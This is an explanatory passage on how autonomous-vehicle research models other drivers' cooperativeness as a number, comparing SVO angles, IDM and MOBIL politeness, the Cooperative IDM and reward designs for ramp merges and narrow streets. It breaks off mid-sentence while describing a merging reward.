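# Modelling how cooperative other drivers are as a continuous variable in autonomous-vehicle decision making

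## Why an autonomous vehicle needs to know whether other drivers will yield

In research on autonomous vehicles, cooperativeness means how far a driver will give up its own progress to let another road user make progress. Some human drivers slow to let a car in from a side road, while others close the gap. An autonomous vehicle has to choose its moves without directly observing which kind of driver it faces. Since about 2019, several research groups have handled this by giving each simulated driver a number, called its driver type, for how cooperative it is, and training driving software among simulated drivers with many different numbers.

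*Cooperation-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Merging in Dense Traffic* (Bouton, Nakhaei et al., 2019) simulates a car on a ramp that must join a main lane at a fixed merge point. Between ten and fourteen cars, each 4 m long, share 150 m of the main lane. They move at around 5 m/s, and some of the gaps between them are under 2 m. With fourteen cars the average gap is less than 7 m, but a 4 m car needs 8 m to merge with 2 m of clearance at each end. The cars on the main lane have priority, so in dense traffic the ramp car can merge only if another driver slows down for it.

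The other situation is a residential street with cars parked along both kerbs. In *Learning to Robustly Negotiate Bi-Directional Lane Usage in High-Conflict Driving Scenarios*, Killing, Villaflor and Dolan (2021) placed two cars at opposite ends of such a street, where they can pass each other only if one pulls into a space between parked cars. Neither has priority, and they cannot communicate. Each can follow the shared lane at up to 8 m/s, pull over to the right, or stop. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Research Could Help Solve Last Mile Delivery Challenges*, a driver who goes regardless of others endangers everyone, but one who always pulls over may never get down the street.

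### Waiting for ever, or crashing

A simple planner predicts where every other car will go, treats those places as occupied, and searches for a path through the remaining space. In a dense merge no space remains, so the car stays on the ramp. Roboticists call this the freezing robot problem. Trautman (2013), in *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds*, analysed it for a robot crossing a university dining hall.

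Better predictions of where pedestrians will go help a robot in a thin crowd, but Trautman argues that they cannot stop it from getting stuck in a dense one. A planner's uncertainty about each pedestrian grows the further ahead it predicts, until the regions where somebody might be cover the whole floor. But even with every pedestrian's exact future path, the planner could fail to find an acceptable path for the robot. It scores each robot path by its length plus penalties for collisions, so when everybody else's path is fixed, the best one depends only on the free space left over. Each extra person takes up some of that space, and above some density no path is worth taking. Any uncertainty makes this worse. Trautman's example is a row of people walking shoulder to shoulder towards the robot, who would have stepped aside if it had kept coming.

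The calculation ignores the fact that people make room for each other. Trautman built a planner that predicts the robot's path and the pedestrians' paths jointly, and tested it in the dining hall as part of a study of 488 runs. A planner without a model of cooperation behaved unsafely more than three times as often. Pedestrians are slow and can sidestep, so we can infer little about cars from that ratio, but the argument about free space applies directly to driving. *A merging interaction model explains human drivers' behaviour* (2023) describes merging as reciprocal, because each driver responds to the other and influences what the other does.

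Trautman also rejects the opposite assumption, that everyone gives way, because it would make the robot "overaggressive and potentially dangerous". Software that learns from experience can develop the same fault. Tang warns in *Towards Learning Multi-agent Negotiations via Self-Play* that if the simulated cars always brake for a merging car, software trained among them will exploit this by driving ultra-aggressively.

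Bouton and colleagues tested how well an autonomous car merges from a ramp when it assumes that all main-lane drivers are equally cooperative. Each main-lane driver had a cooperation level between 0 and 1. A driver at 1 slows down if it predicts that the ramp car will reach the merge point first, and a driver at 0 ignores the ramp car until that car crosses the merge point. Before each move, the ramp car's planner simulated many possible futures and chose the move with the best results. They ran 1,000 merges with each version of the planner that assumed the same level for every driver. A run counted as frozen if the car had not travelled 50 m past the merge point within 50 seconds.

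The planner that assumed nobody yields was the slowest and froze most often. The one that assumed everybody yields was the quickest and most aggressive, and the one that assumed a cooperation level of 0.5 fell between them. All three collided in far more than 1% of runs, so assuming nobody yields slowed the planner without making it safe. When Bouton and colleagues gave the planner every driver's true cooperation level, it had no collisions.

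That is good evidence that it helps to know how cooperative other drivers are. However, the informed planner also had an exact model of how the simulated drivers behave, which no real vehicle will have. It still froze in a significant number of runs, which Bouton and colleagues attribute to its having only half a second to compute each decision. Some of the freezing in the other versions probably has the same cause.

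### Learning to drive by trial and error

Most work on driver types uses reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error, usually in simulation, to increase a numerical score.

The *state* is everything that matters at one moment: the position, speed and acceleration of every car, and the cooperativeness of every driver. An *observation* is the part of the state that one driver can perceive. The ramp car perceives its own motion and the positions and speeds of up to four nearby cars, but not their drivers' cooperativeness. Researchers call this *partial observability*. A *policy* is the function, usually a neural network, that maps a driver's observations to its actions. Here it picks one of seven actions, such as accelerating a little harder or braking at 4 m/s². An *episode* is one simulated encounter, from the starting positions to success, collision or time-out.

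The *reward* is the score. Bouton and colleagues gave +1 for reaching the goal and −1 for a collision. They gave nothing for speed as such, because the *discount factor* takes care of it. This is a number $\gamma$ below 1 that shrinks a reward for every step the driver has to wait for it, so that the total over an episode is

$$R = \sum_{t} \gamma^t r_t ,$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$. With $\gamma = 0.95$ and steps of half a second, reaching the goal after 10 seconds is worth about 0.36, after 20 seconds about 0.13, and after 50 seconds less than 0.01. Reinforcement learning adjusts the policy so as to raise the average of $R$.

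Training can also produce a policy that freezes. When Bouton and colleagues trained a policy in dense traffic from the start, it learned to stay still in the merge lane. This is probably because a car that never moves scores 0, while an untrained policy that crashes in most attempts averages less than 0. They avoided this by training first in sparser traffic, where attempts succeed more often.

A *Markov game* extends the setting from one learning driver to several drivers who act on the same state, each with its own policy, observations and reward. The game is fully cooperative if all the rewards are identical, and competitive if one driver's gain is always another's loss. Driving mixes the two, since both drivers on the narrow street lose from a crash, yet each would like to go first. Killing and colleagues point out that in such a mixed game a driver cannot work out what the other one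 wants by looking at its own reward. It therefore cannot determine how cooperative the other driver is by reasoning only from its own side.

A driving policy also needs other vehicles to train against. In *self-play*, copies of the policy drive all or most of the vehicles, so the other drivers improve as it does. Tang started with a policy trained among rule-based cars, then repeatedly replaced some of those cars with earlier versions of the policy. Over these rounds, the rate of successful merges at a simulated junction where two streams of traffic cross lanes rose from 63% to over 98%.

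### The Intelligent Driver Model

Simulations also need ordinary drivers who do not learn. The usual choice is the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), which Treiber, Hennecke and Helbing, in *Congested Traffic States in Empirical Observations and Microscopic Simulations*, used to reproduce jams on German freeways. It computes a car's acceleration $\dot v$ from its speed $v$, the gap $s$ to the car ahead, and the speed $\Delta v$ at which it is closing on that car:

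$$\dot v = a - a\,(v/v_0)^{\delta} - a\,(s^*/s)^2, \qquad s^* = s_0 + vT + \frac{v\,\Delta v}{2\sqrt{ab}} .$$

Here $v_0$ is the driver's desired speed, $a$ the maximum acceleration, $b$ a comfortable rate of braking, $s_0$ the gap the driver keeps at a standstill, and $T$ the time in seconds the driver likes to stay behind the car ahead. The exponent $\delta$ sets how the acceleration decreases near $v_0$. The term with $v_0$ makes the car speed up until it reaches the desired speed. The term with $s^*$, the desired gap, makes it brake when the actual gap is too small.

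This example uses Treiber and colleagues' values of $a = 0.73$ m/s², $b = 1.67$ m/s², $T = 1.6$ s and $\delta = 4$, with $s_0 = 2$ m. According to *The Intelligent-Driver Model and its Variants*, an online guide, it is mainly the desired speed that has to change for city traffic, so $v_0$ is set to 50 km/h, or 13.9 m/s. A car doing 5 m/s behind another car at the same speed then has a desired gap of $2 + 5 \times 1.6 = 10$ m. At a gap of 10 m, its acceleration is −0.01 m/s², so it holds its speed. At 20 m, it accelerates at about 0.5 m/s². At 5 m, it brakes at 2.2 m/s², which is harder than the comfortable rate. If the gap is 10 m but the car ahead is 1 m/s slower, the desired gap grows to about 12.3 m and the car brakes gently, at 0.4 m/s².

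Treiber and colleagues built the model for a single lane, and its formula has no term for a car on a ramp. Consider a main-lane driver who is 10 m behind the next car in the lane, while a ramp car travelling at the same speed is 5 m ahead on the ramp. If the driver considers only the main lane, the gap in the formula is 10 m and the driver carries on. If the driver treats the ramp car as the car ahead, the gap is 5 m and the driver brakes at 2.2 m/s². Whether the driver yields therefore depends on which gap the driver responds to, and this cannot be observed from the ramp car.

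### Right of way, intention and driver type

Three different facts bear on whether another car will give way, and it is easy to run them together.

*Right of way* is the legal priority of one road user over another, and it is public information. *Interaction-aware Decision Making with Adaptive Strategies under Merging Scenarios* (Hu, Nakhaei and colleagues, 2019) takes it from the map as a 0 or a 1, which changes when a car moves from a ramp onto the main road. If everybody drove strictly by it, there would be little to estimate, but traffic would flow badly. Hu and colleagues found this when they trained a policy among robot cars that applied the rules to the letter. The policy succeeded in 93 of 100 random merges, but in only 64 did every car get through without a penalty, such as one for forcing another car to brake hard. After further training among other learning drivers, the figures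 were 100 and 95. The comparison somewhat favours the further-trained policy, because it also drove the surrounding cars in both tests. But the rule-following cars also crashed where two roads had equal priority, because both cars went, and this failure did not depend on which policy drove the surrounding cars.

The law doesn't specify who should yield on the narrow street, and fixed rules of thumb do only moderately well. Killing and colleagues tested a rule that pulls over at the next space once the oncoming car is within 90 m, which got through 89.1% of the time. A second rule, which projects both cars forward and heads for the furthest space it can safely reach, managed 96.4%. Both failed mostly when the starting positions were nearly symmetrical, because the two cars then have the same options and the same rule gives both the same answer.

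*Intention* is what a driver will do next. It can change within a second, and it shows in how the car moves. In one merge that Hu and colleagues describe, a ramp car slightly ahead of a main-lane car speeds up, holds its speed as the other car responds, then accelerates again once the main-lane car is clearly slowing. On the simulated narrow street, drivers reconsider every 0.2 to 0.3 seconds, so a car that is pulling over may soon return to the shared lane.

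*Driver type* is the lasting disposition behind those decisions. The models treat it as fixed for the whole episode and known only to that driver. It is closely related to social value orientation, a psychological measure of how a person weighs their own reward against another's. Type influences intention but does not determine it. A very cooperative driver who is well ahead will still go first, and a selfish one will stop if the car in front has stopped. A driver may also fail to give way for reasons unrelated to disposition; Trautman mentions a pedestrian who has not seen the robot. Whether a driver brakes on one occasion is therefore weak evidence about their type.

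### Two uses for the number

A driver's type can be an input to its own policy, which researchers call conditioning. Hu and colleagues use a single network to drive every car and give it each driver's type as a number from −2 (less cooperative) to 2 (very cooperative). When they raised only the merging car's number in one test scene, its average merge time went up. A broader form, reward conditioning, is common in 2026 and uses the weights in each driver's own reward as the extra inputs. Sisask et al. (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, draw separate penalties for each driver for hitting another car and for leaving the road, so that some drivers avoid collisions above all else and others largely ignore them. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) also randomises each driver's weights during training, then fixes them at one set of values when the trained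 policy is used. The collision and road-edge penalties describe caution more than cooperativeness, but the mechanism is the same.

Other road users don't know how cooperative a driver is and have to estimate it. In one version of Bouton and colleagues' dense merge, the car on the ramp keeps a probability that each nearby driver is the yielding kind and updates it as the cars move. In the narrow-street scenario, Killing and colleagues give each driver its own cooperativeness as an input but not the other driver's, so it can infer how cooperative the oncoming driver is only from how that car moves.

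## Choosing what the number measures and its scale

Psychologists put a number on cooperativeness before roboticists did. *Measuring Social Value Orientation* (Murphy, Ackermann and Handgraaf, 2011) describes social value orientation (SVO) as how much a person will sacrifice to make someone else better off, or perhaps worse off. Cooperativeness in driving is nearly the same, with progress along the road in place of money.

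Researchers who simulate drivers have given the number several incompatible meanings. Depending on the paper, a value of 0.5 can mean that a driver cares equally about both cars' speeds, yields only to a car that would arrive in less than half the time the driver would take, or yields on half of all occasions.

### The SVO angle

Suppose a person divides money with a stranger. Plot the person's own payoff on the horizontal axis and the stranger's on the vertical one, and a preference becomes a direction in that plane. Schwarting, Pierson and colleagues, in *Social behavior for autonomous vehicles*, apply this to two drivers. Driver 1 acts to maximise

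$$g_1 = \cos(\varphi_1)\, r_1 + \sin(\varphi_1)\, r_2 ,$$

where $r_1$ is the driver's own reward, $r_2$ is the other driver's, and $\varphi_1$ is driver 1's SVO. At about 90 degrees the driver is altruistic and cares only about the other's reward. At 45 degrees the driver is prosocial and weighs the two equally. At 0 degrees the driver is egoistic, and at −45 degrees competitive, which means that the driver wants to come out ahead and counts the other's loss as a gain. These are points on a continuum. Egoists can still cooperate, since two egoistic drivers will coordinate when both benefit.

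Two psychological measures produce such an angle. In the ring measure, a person makes 24 choices between pairs of payoffs that lie on a circle, and the sum of the choices gives the angle. UBC Sauder's *Ring Measure of Social Values* cites Liebrand (1984) and Liebrand and McClintock (1988) for this method. Murphy and colleagues proposed the slider measure because the ring measure gave inconsistent results. When they gave the ring measure to 44 people twice, two weeks apart, only 68% landed in the same category both times, and the two sets of angles correlated at 0.60. For the slider measure, with 46 people and a week between sessions, the figures were 89% and 0.92.

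The slider measure has six main questions. In one of them the person picks any number between 50 and 100 to keep, and the other person gets 150 minus that number. The score is

$$\text{SVO} = \arctan\left(\frac{\bar A_o - 50}{\bar A_s - 50}\right),$$

where $\bar A_s$ is the average amount kept and $\bar A_o$ the average amount given. Somebody who always gives the other person as much as possible keeps 70 on average and gives 86.7, which makes the score 61.4 degrees. A perfect competitor scores −16.3 degrees.

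So a degree on the slider measure is not the same as a degree in the utility formula, because the six questions cover only part of the circle, which squeezes the scores together. Putting volunteers' slider scores straight into the formula would give no driver above 61 degrees and would make competitors look almost egoistic. The slider measure can also miss competitors. *Wherefore art thou competitors?*, a 2024 study of 8,021 people in 31 countries and regions, found fewer competitors with it than with a test that offers three options, partly because many of the sliders have no competitive option.

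Scores from either measure predict behaviour only weakly. When Murphy and colleagues had 100 people complete the slider measure and then play one round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, the correlation between angle and cooperation was 0.24. It is also unclear whether scores from money games carry over to driving.

The formula also leaves out a common motive, the preference for equal outcomes. Because it is a weighted sum, a driver at 45 degrees is indifferent between both cars losing 3 seconds and one car losing 6, though many people would prefer the equal split. Murphy and colleagues added nine optional sliders to separate people who want equal outcomes from people who want the largest total, and the formula can represent only the second group.

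### A weight from 0 to 0.5

For the narrow street, Killing and colleagues use a plain weight $c$. Apart from a constant factor, the driver's reward is

$$(1-c)\,v_{\text{ego}} + c\,v_{\text{opp}}, \qquad 0 \le c \le 0.5 ,$$

where $v_{\text{ego}}$ is the driver's own speed and $v_{\text{opp}}$ the speed of the oncoming car. At $c = 0$ only the driver's own progress counts. At $c = 0.5$ the driver is indifferent to which car gets through first.

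The ratio of the two weights determines what the driver will give up, so the scales convert by matching ratios:

$$\tan\varphi = \frac{c}{1-c}, \qquad c = \frac{\tan\varphi}{1+\tan\varphi} .$$

A weight of 0.3 therefore corresponds to an angle of 23.2 degrees. A person with that weight would value a payment of 100 to themselves and 50 to the other person the same as a payment of 85 to each.

If yielding would lose a driver 2 seconds and save the other driver 5, the driver prefers to yield when $5\sin\varphi > 2\cos\varphi$, or $\tan\varphi > 0.4$. This holds for $\varphi$ above about 21.8 degrees, or $c$ above about 0.29. To save the other driver the same 5 seconds, a prosocial driver would give up 4.9 seconds, while an egoist would not give up even a tenth of a second.

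The threshold depends on what the reward includes. If it includes the discomfort of braking, and the driver minds that as much as losing another second, yielding is as bad for the driver as losing 3 seconds, and the threshold rises to 31 degrees, or $c = 0.375$. Two research groups that include different things in the reward can therefore infer different angles from the same driver yielding.

A smaller problem with the conversion is that the weights $1-c$ and $c$ always add up to 1, while $\cos\varphi$ and $\sin\varphi$ add up to about 1.41 at 45 degrees. This does not affect the driver's choices if the reward is only the weighted sum. But if the reward also has a fixed collision penalty outside the sum, a prosocial driver under the SVO formula weighs progress 41% more heavily against a crash than the matching driver under the linear formula.

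The range from 0 to 0.5 covers 0 to 45 degrees. It excludes competitive drivers, who would hold up their own car to keep the other from getting through, and altruists, who put the other's progress above their own. Extending the range above 0.5 would include altruists, but extending it below 0 would include only mild competitors. No value of $c$ reaches −45 degrees, because the competitive weights there are 1 and −1, which add up to 0, while the weights set by $c$ always add up to 1.

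### Politeness when changing lane

Traffic engineers put a similar number into a lane-change rule called MOBIL, short for "minimising overall braking induced by lane changes". A driver first checks that the car it would pull in front of would not have to brake harder than a safe limit. It then compares accelerations, which usually come from the IDM. Treiber and Kesting (2010), in *An Open-Source Microscopic Traffic Simulator*, give the condition for changing lane as

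$$D_{\text{driver}} + p\,(D_{\text{new}} + D_{\text{old}}) > \Delta a_{\text{th}} .$$

Each $D$ is a car's acceleration after the lane change minus its acceleration before. $D_{\text{new}}$ is for the new follower, the car behind in the lane the driver moves into, and $D_{\text{old}}$ is for the old follower, the car behind in the lane the driver leaves. The threshold $\Delta a_{\text{th}}$ prevents lane changes for a trivial gain, and $p$ is the politeness factor.

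If all the cars are travelling at 5 m/s with the IDM settings from the earlier example, a driver 10 m behind the next car would gain 0.55 m/s² of acceleration by moving to a lane with 20 m of clear road ahead. The car behind in that lane would then be 10 m behind the driver instead of 34 m behind the car in front, which would lower its acceleration by 0.67 m/s². With a threshold of 0.1 m/s² and nobody behind in the old lane, the driver changes lane if $p$ is below about 0.67. If there is also a car 10 m behind in the old lane, its acceleration rises by 0.60 m/s² when the driver leaves. This nearly offsets the new follower's loss, so even a driver with $p = 1$ changes lane.

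This second effect is deliberate. According to *Modeling lane-changing decisions with MOBIL*, politeness stops drivers from obstructing others for a marginal gain and lets a "pushy" driver get a slower driver ahead to move over.

The driver's own gain has a weight of 1, so $p = \tan\varphi$ if both formulas count the same things. Typical values of $p$ run from 0 to 0.5, which correspond to angles of 0 to 26.6 degrees, and *Agents for Traffic Simulation* (2008) reports realistic lane changes from about $p = 0.2$. In *Effects of Controller Heterogeneity on Autonomous Vehicle Traffic* (2020), $p$ can be any real number, with positive values for altruism, 0 for egoism and negative values for aggressiveness. The label "aggressiveness" is doubtful, because *Exploratory Study in Calibrating the Politeness Factor of MOBIL* (Taguiam, Pacson and Palmiano, 2019), which calibrated $p$ for drivers in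 the Philippines, concluded that a negative value does not always mean malice.

| Driver | SVO angle $\varphi$ | Weight $c$ | Politeness $p$ | Most the driver would lose to save the other 5 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competitive | −45° | none | −1 | nothing; would lose up to 5 s to cost the other 5 s |
| Egoistic | 0° | 0 | 0 | nothing |
| | 14.0° | 0.2 | 0.25 | 1.25 s |
| | 23.2° | 0.3 | 0.43 | 2.1 s |
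| Prosocial | 45° | 0.5 | 1 | 5 s |
| Altruistic | 90° | 1 | no finite value | any amount |

*Robustness and Adaptability of Reinforcement Learning based Cooperative Autonomous Driving* (Valiente, Toghi and colleagues, 2022) uses a different conversion from the one in the table. For its simulated human drivers, it sets $p = \sin\varphi$ and leaves the driver's own weight at 1. A human driver at 90 degrees therefore counts their own gain as much as everyone else's, which is 45 degrees in Schwarting and colleagues' formula. For the autonomous cars, the paper uses both the cosine and the sine, so 90 degrees describes an altruistic autonomous car but only a prosocial human driver.

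The politeness factor $p$ affects only lane-change decisions. A main-lane driver who stays in lane follows the IDM, which does not include $p$, so $p$ cannot describe a driver who brakes to let a car in from a ramp.

### How clearly ahead the other car must be

Bouton and colleagues wanted a number for exactly that driver. Their extension of the IDM, the Cooperative IDM, gives each main-lane driver a cooperation level $c$ between 0 and 1. The driver estimates how long each car will take to reach the merge point if both hold their speed: $TTM_a$ for its own car and $TTM_b$ for the ramp car. If

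$$TTM_b < c \times TTM_a ,$$

the driver treats the ramp car as the car ahead and keeps its distance accordingly. Otherwise it follows the ordinary IDM and considers only its own lane.

A main-lane driver 4 seconds from the merge point, with a ramp car 3 seconds away, reacts only if $c$ is above 0.75. As both cars approach at steady speeds, the ramp car stays one second ahead, and that second becomes a larger share of the time left. A driver with $c = 0.6$ ignores the ramp car at 4 seconds and starts to yield at 2.5 seconds, when the ramp car is 1.5 seconds away. A driver with $c = 0.3$ starts to yield at about 1.4 seconds, which at 5 m/s is 7 m from the merge point. In general, a driver starts to yield to a ramp car $L$ seconds ahead when $L/(1-c)$ seconds from the merge point. In this situation $c$ mostly sets how late a driver yields, so a driver with a low value more often brakes hard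 close to the merge point than refuses to yield.

The rule does not weigh the driver's losses against the other driver's gains, so $c$ has no equivalent angle. If yielding would delay the driver by 2 seconds and save the other driver 5, we still need to know where the two cars are to predict whether a Cooperative IDM driver yields. Because $c$ never exceeds 1, the model also cannot produce a driver who lets in a car that would reach the merge point second. The rule assumes constant speed, so a car stopped on the ramp would never reach the merge point, and even the most cooperative driver passes it. Real drivers do let in cars stopped at the end of a ramp. Bouton and colleagues accept that the model may not match human driving precisely, and value it for the range of behaviour it produces.

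A follow-up paper, *Reinforcement Learning with Iterative Reasoning for Merging in Dense Traffic* (Bouton, Nakhaei and colleagues, 2020), keeps the symbol $c$ and its range but redefines it as the probability that a driver yields to a car that enters a certain area in front of them. A driver with $c = 0.5$ therefore yields at random half the time, whereas in the 2019 model a driver with that value always does the same thing in the same situation.

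### A scale without units

Hu and colleagues describe driver type with a number $b$ between −2 and 2, which sets the reward for getting through the merge safely at $(15b + 50)/4$. The limits have meaning only through this reward, which is 5 for a driver at −2, 12.5 at 0 and 20 at 2.

On this scale, 0 is the midpoint, not egoism, and a negative value does not mean that a driver wants others to lose. The type changes only the size of the driver's own reward for finishing, so it does not specify how the driver weighs their own time against anyone else's. One would have to train the policy and observe it to learn whether a driver with $b = 1$ would give up 2 seconds to save another driver 5.

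### Whether one number is enough

All of these definitions place drivers on a single scale. Valiente and colleagues object that this scale often mixes egoism, which concerns a driver's aims, with aggressiveness, which concerns behaviour such as speeding or changing lane suddenly. The two go together, but an egoistic driver can also be cautious, for instance by driving slowly purely for their own protection.

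A driver can leave room for a merging car without meaning to cooperate, as the parameters Valiente and colleagues give their simulated drivers show. An aggressive driver prefers a gap of 1 m plus the distance covered in 0.5 seconds, and a conservative driver prefers 6 m plus the distance covered in 3 seconds. At 5 m/s these gaps are 3.5 m and 21 m. A merging car needs only 8 m, so the conservative driver leaves room for a car on the ramp without considering it. An observer who took the gap as a sign of goodwill would be wrong, and might then wrongly expect the same driver to give way where doing so required a sacrifice.

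Their simulation, however, gives the aggressive driver type a politeness of 0, the moderate type 0.3 and the conservative type 1. Caution and politeness therefore rise together, and the simulation leaves out the egoistic but cautious driver they give as an example.

Treiber and Kesting write that the IDM's settings for acceleration, comfortable braking and following time correspond to agility, anticipation and following distance, which are nearly independent aspects of driving style. Politeness would be a fourth aspect.

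Tian, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *SocialDriveGen*, argue that the SVO angle, as a single axis, puts a reckless driver, who cares little about either party, in the same place as a selfish one, who cares a great deal about themselves. This follows from the formula, in which the squares of the weights $\cos\varphi$ and $\sin\varphi$ always sum to 1. Changing the angle can shift concern from one party to the other but can never make it small for both.

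They also argue that a driver cannot care about another's goals, because those are usually invisible. A driver can only care about things that anyone would want, such as safety and comfort. Their alternative is

$$R_i = \lambda\left(\cos\varphi \, R^{i}_{\text{int}} + \sin\varphi \, R^{-i}_{\text{int}}\right) + R^{i}_{\text{ext}} .$$

Here $R_{\text{int}}$ covers comfort, safety and ordinary good driving, for the driver ($i$) and for the other car ($-i$). $R^{i}_{\text{ext}}$ covers the driver's own task, such as completing a lane change. The angle $\varphi$ sets how drivers divide their concern between themselves and the other car, and $\lambda$ sets how much that concern counts relative to the task. A selfish driver has a high $\lambda$ and an angle of 0, and a reckless one has a low $\lambda$.

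The second objection is weaker in the situations where researchers have mostly used driver types. A car on a ramp obviously wants to join the road, and a car coming down a narrow street wants to get past. Killing and colleagues' driver needs only the other car's speed, which it can see. The objection is stronger at a junction, where another car might be going straight on or turning.

To test the formula, Tian and colleagues started from recorded traffic in the Argoverse 2 dataset. A language model proposed an interaction between two cars, and a diffusion model, which turns random noise into vehicle paths step by step, generated paths that scored well on the formula. The team measured the share of scenarios in which the cars came within 4 seconds of a collision, and how well the driver did at its task.

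| $\lambda$ | $\varphi$ | Within 4 s of a collision | Task reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0° | 67.27% | 0.37 |
| 1.0 | 45° | 63.64% | 0.48 |
| 1.0 | −45° | 72.73% | 0.31 |
| 0.5 | 0° | 65.45% | 0.60 |
| 0.3 | 0° | 69.09% | 0.69 |

Changing the angle shifts the share of close encounters in the expected direction, but only slightly. All of the percentages are whole multiples of 1/55, which suggests a test on 55 scenarios. If so, the prosocial setting differs from the egoistic one by two scenarios, and the competitive setting by three. Lowering $\lambda$ raises the task reward a great deal, which is almost certain to happen when everything that competes with the task gets less weight. It hardly changes the share of close encounters, so the supposedly reckless driver is not clearly more dangerous than the selfish one. Tian and colleagues did not compare their formula with a one-axis version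 or with how particular people drive. They write in the abstract that the scenarios make driving policies more robust, but they did not train a policy in any of the experiments.

The argument about recklessness is sound without these results, but every extra number multiplies the kinds of driver a policy has to be trained with. With eleven evenly spaced values on each scale, one scale gives 11 kinds of driver, two give 121 and three give 1,331. The numbers also become harder to estimate. Valiente and colleagues doubt that a car can work out even one trait of a driver it meets briefly at a junction, and a driver who brakes once could have a high $\varphi$, be cautious, or both. With one number, a researcher can raise it and check whether the driver yields more.

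A model can also represent recklessness without adding a dimension to the measure of cooperativeness. Sisask and colleagues' separate collision penalty for each driver has much of the same effect as $\lambda$, and a simulation can vary it alongside a one-dimensional driver type. The driver type then measures only how a driver trades its own progress against someone else's.

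## Writing cooperativeness into the reward

A driver's cooperativeness value affects a simulation only if it changes how the simulated car drives. Researchers can write the value into a driving rule, as Bouton and colleagues did with the Cooperative IDM. They can also put it in the driver's reward and use reinforcement learning to find the behaviour that earns the most reward, as Killing and colleagues did for the narrow street and Hu and colleagues did for the merge.

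### Rule or reward

The main advantage of a rule is that anyone can check it on paper. A Cooperative IDM driver never acts at random, so we can work out in advance when it will brake. It also needs no training.

Mistakes in a rule are also easy to find. *A Hybrid Rule-Based and Data-Driven Approach to Driver Modeling through Particle Filtering* (2021) gives a version of the Cooperative IDM with the two arrival times swapped, so that a main-lane driver yields if its own time to the merge point is less than $c$ times the ramp car's. Trying two arrival times is enough to show the mistake, since a driver with $c = 0.8$ who is 3 seconds away would brake for a ramp car 4 seconds away. The same driver would ignore a ramp car that was clearly ahead. The swap may only be a misprint, because the paper describes a cooperative driver in the usual way.

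When a driver model is written as a rule, somebody has to decide what the driver does in every situation. Bouton and colleagues' rule considers one ramp car, so the 2021 paper had to add a search for the ramp car with the closest arrival time. Hu and colleagues wrote a rule for comparison in which a driver looks for a car on the other road at a similar distance from the merge point and follows both that car and the one in front. The rule works only when the other car is ahead. If it is alongside or slightly behind, the driver does not slow down, and the other car has too little time to react.

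A rule is also only as realistic as its author's assumptions about driving. According to the review *Twenty-Five Years of the Intelligent Driver Model* (2025), most studies use the IDM to simulate background traffic without testing it as a hypothesis about behaviour, and its use in cooperative merging lacks "rigorous behavioral grounding".

With a reward, the researcher specifies what the driver cares about, and the driver learns through training what to do at a gap of 10 m, a gap of 40 m, or next to a stopped car. Hu and colleagues also used a reward because they needed realistic drivers for their merging policy to interact with during development, and nobody had a model of those drivers. Training all the drivers together supplies them.

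The disadvantage is that designers don't know how the policy will behave until training has finished, and small changes to the reward can have large effects. Bouton and colleagues considered rewarding the ramp car for moving forward at each step, but used only rewards for success and collision because a more complex reward often needs a lot of tuning. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, reviewed 19 publications and asked some of the researchers how they had arrived at their rewards. All eight groups that described the process had adjusted the reward by hand until the policy drove satisfactorily. A reward tuned in this way may work only in the situations its designers observed.

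Most systems mix the two approaches. In Hu and colleagues' system, a rule removes any action that would break the speed limit or bring the car too close to the one in front, and the policy chooses from the rest. Killing and colleagues' policy only picks one of three manoeuvres, and conventional controllers do the steering and braking. In both systems, the reward governs how the car negotiates with other drivers.

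### The narrow-street reward

At every step, Killing and colleagues give a driver a reward equal to a tenth of its own speed in metres per second when the oncoming car is more than 80 m away. Within 80 m, the reward is a tenth of the weighted sum given earlier, $(1-c)\,v_{\text{ego}} + c\,v_{\text{opp}}$. Two cars driving towards each other, each at 8 m/s, close an 80 m gap in 5 seconds, so $c$ starts to affect the reward about 5 seconds before they would meet.

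Suppose one car drives through at 8 m/s while the other stands still. The driver's pay per step depends on which car it is in:

| $c$ | Driver goes, other waits | Driver waits, other goes | Loss per step from waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0 | 0.80 |
| 0.3 | 0.56 | 0.24 | 0.32 |
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0 |

If both cars stop, both drivers receive zero reward, however cooperative they are. If both cars are moving at 8 m/s, each driver receives a reward of 0.8. Even the most cooperative driver therefore prefers keeping both cars moving, for example by pulling over early into a long space, to politely stopping and blocking the road.

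The remaining reward terms do not depend on $c$. A driver receives 8 for getting through, as much as for ten steps at full speed. The penalty for running out of time is 3. The penalty for a collision is the driver's own speed in m/s or 3, whichever is larger, so it is 8 for a crash at 8 m/s and 3 for a crash at walking pace. Killing and colleagues intended this to make drivers slow down in critical situations.

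At each step, a driver at $c = 0.5$ is indifferent between going and waiting, but a driver who waits takes longer to finish and so collects reward for longer. Over a whole trip, speed adds up to distance, which is the same whether or not the driver waited. Without discounting, an egoist would therefore receive the same total reward either way, and any driver with $c$ above 0 would receive more by waiting. The only incentive to hurry comes from the discount factor and the time limit.

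A simplified calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose one car has to stand still while the other passes, after which both drive at 8 m/s, and the driver needs $T$ steps of driving to finish. Leaving aside collisions and the time limit, going first earns more when

$$c < \tfrac{1}{2}\left[1 - \gamma^{T}(10\gamma - 9)\right].$$

With a discount factor of $\gamma = 0.9$, the point of indifference is exactly $c = 0.5$, as Killing and colleagues intended. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and 40 steps left to drive, it is about 0.2, so a driver at 0.3 would rather wait, contrary to the table. The paper does not state the discount factor, but raising $c$ makes waiting more attractive whatever its value, so a higher $c$ still means a more cooperative driver.

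The reward does less well on one of the checks that Knox and colleagues propose, which compares a trip that ends in a crash halfway with a car that never leaves its parking place. Nearly everyone would prefer the parked car, but seven of the nine published rewards they could evaluate scored the crash higher. Killing and colleagues' reward has the same fault when, as in that comparison, rewards are not discounted. Seven steps at 8 m/s earn 5.6, and a crash then brings the total to −2.4, while a car that stays put until time runs out scores −3. The crash penalty is therefore too small to express how bad a real collision is, though the trained policy need not crash often, because getting through scores far higher than either outcome.

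### The merging reward

Hu and colleagues use a driver type $b$ that sets only the reward for passing the merge safely, which rises from 5 for the least cooperative driver ($b = -2$) to 20 for the most cooperative ($b = 2$). They do not reward speed.

The other payments are penalties. A driver who makes another car brake hard loses 5. Each sudden brake within 50 m of the merge point costs 1, which counts only in a joint reward that adds up the rewards of all drivers. Collisions cost

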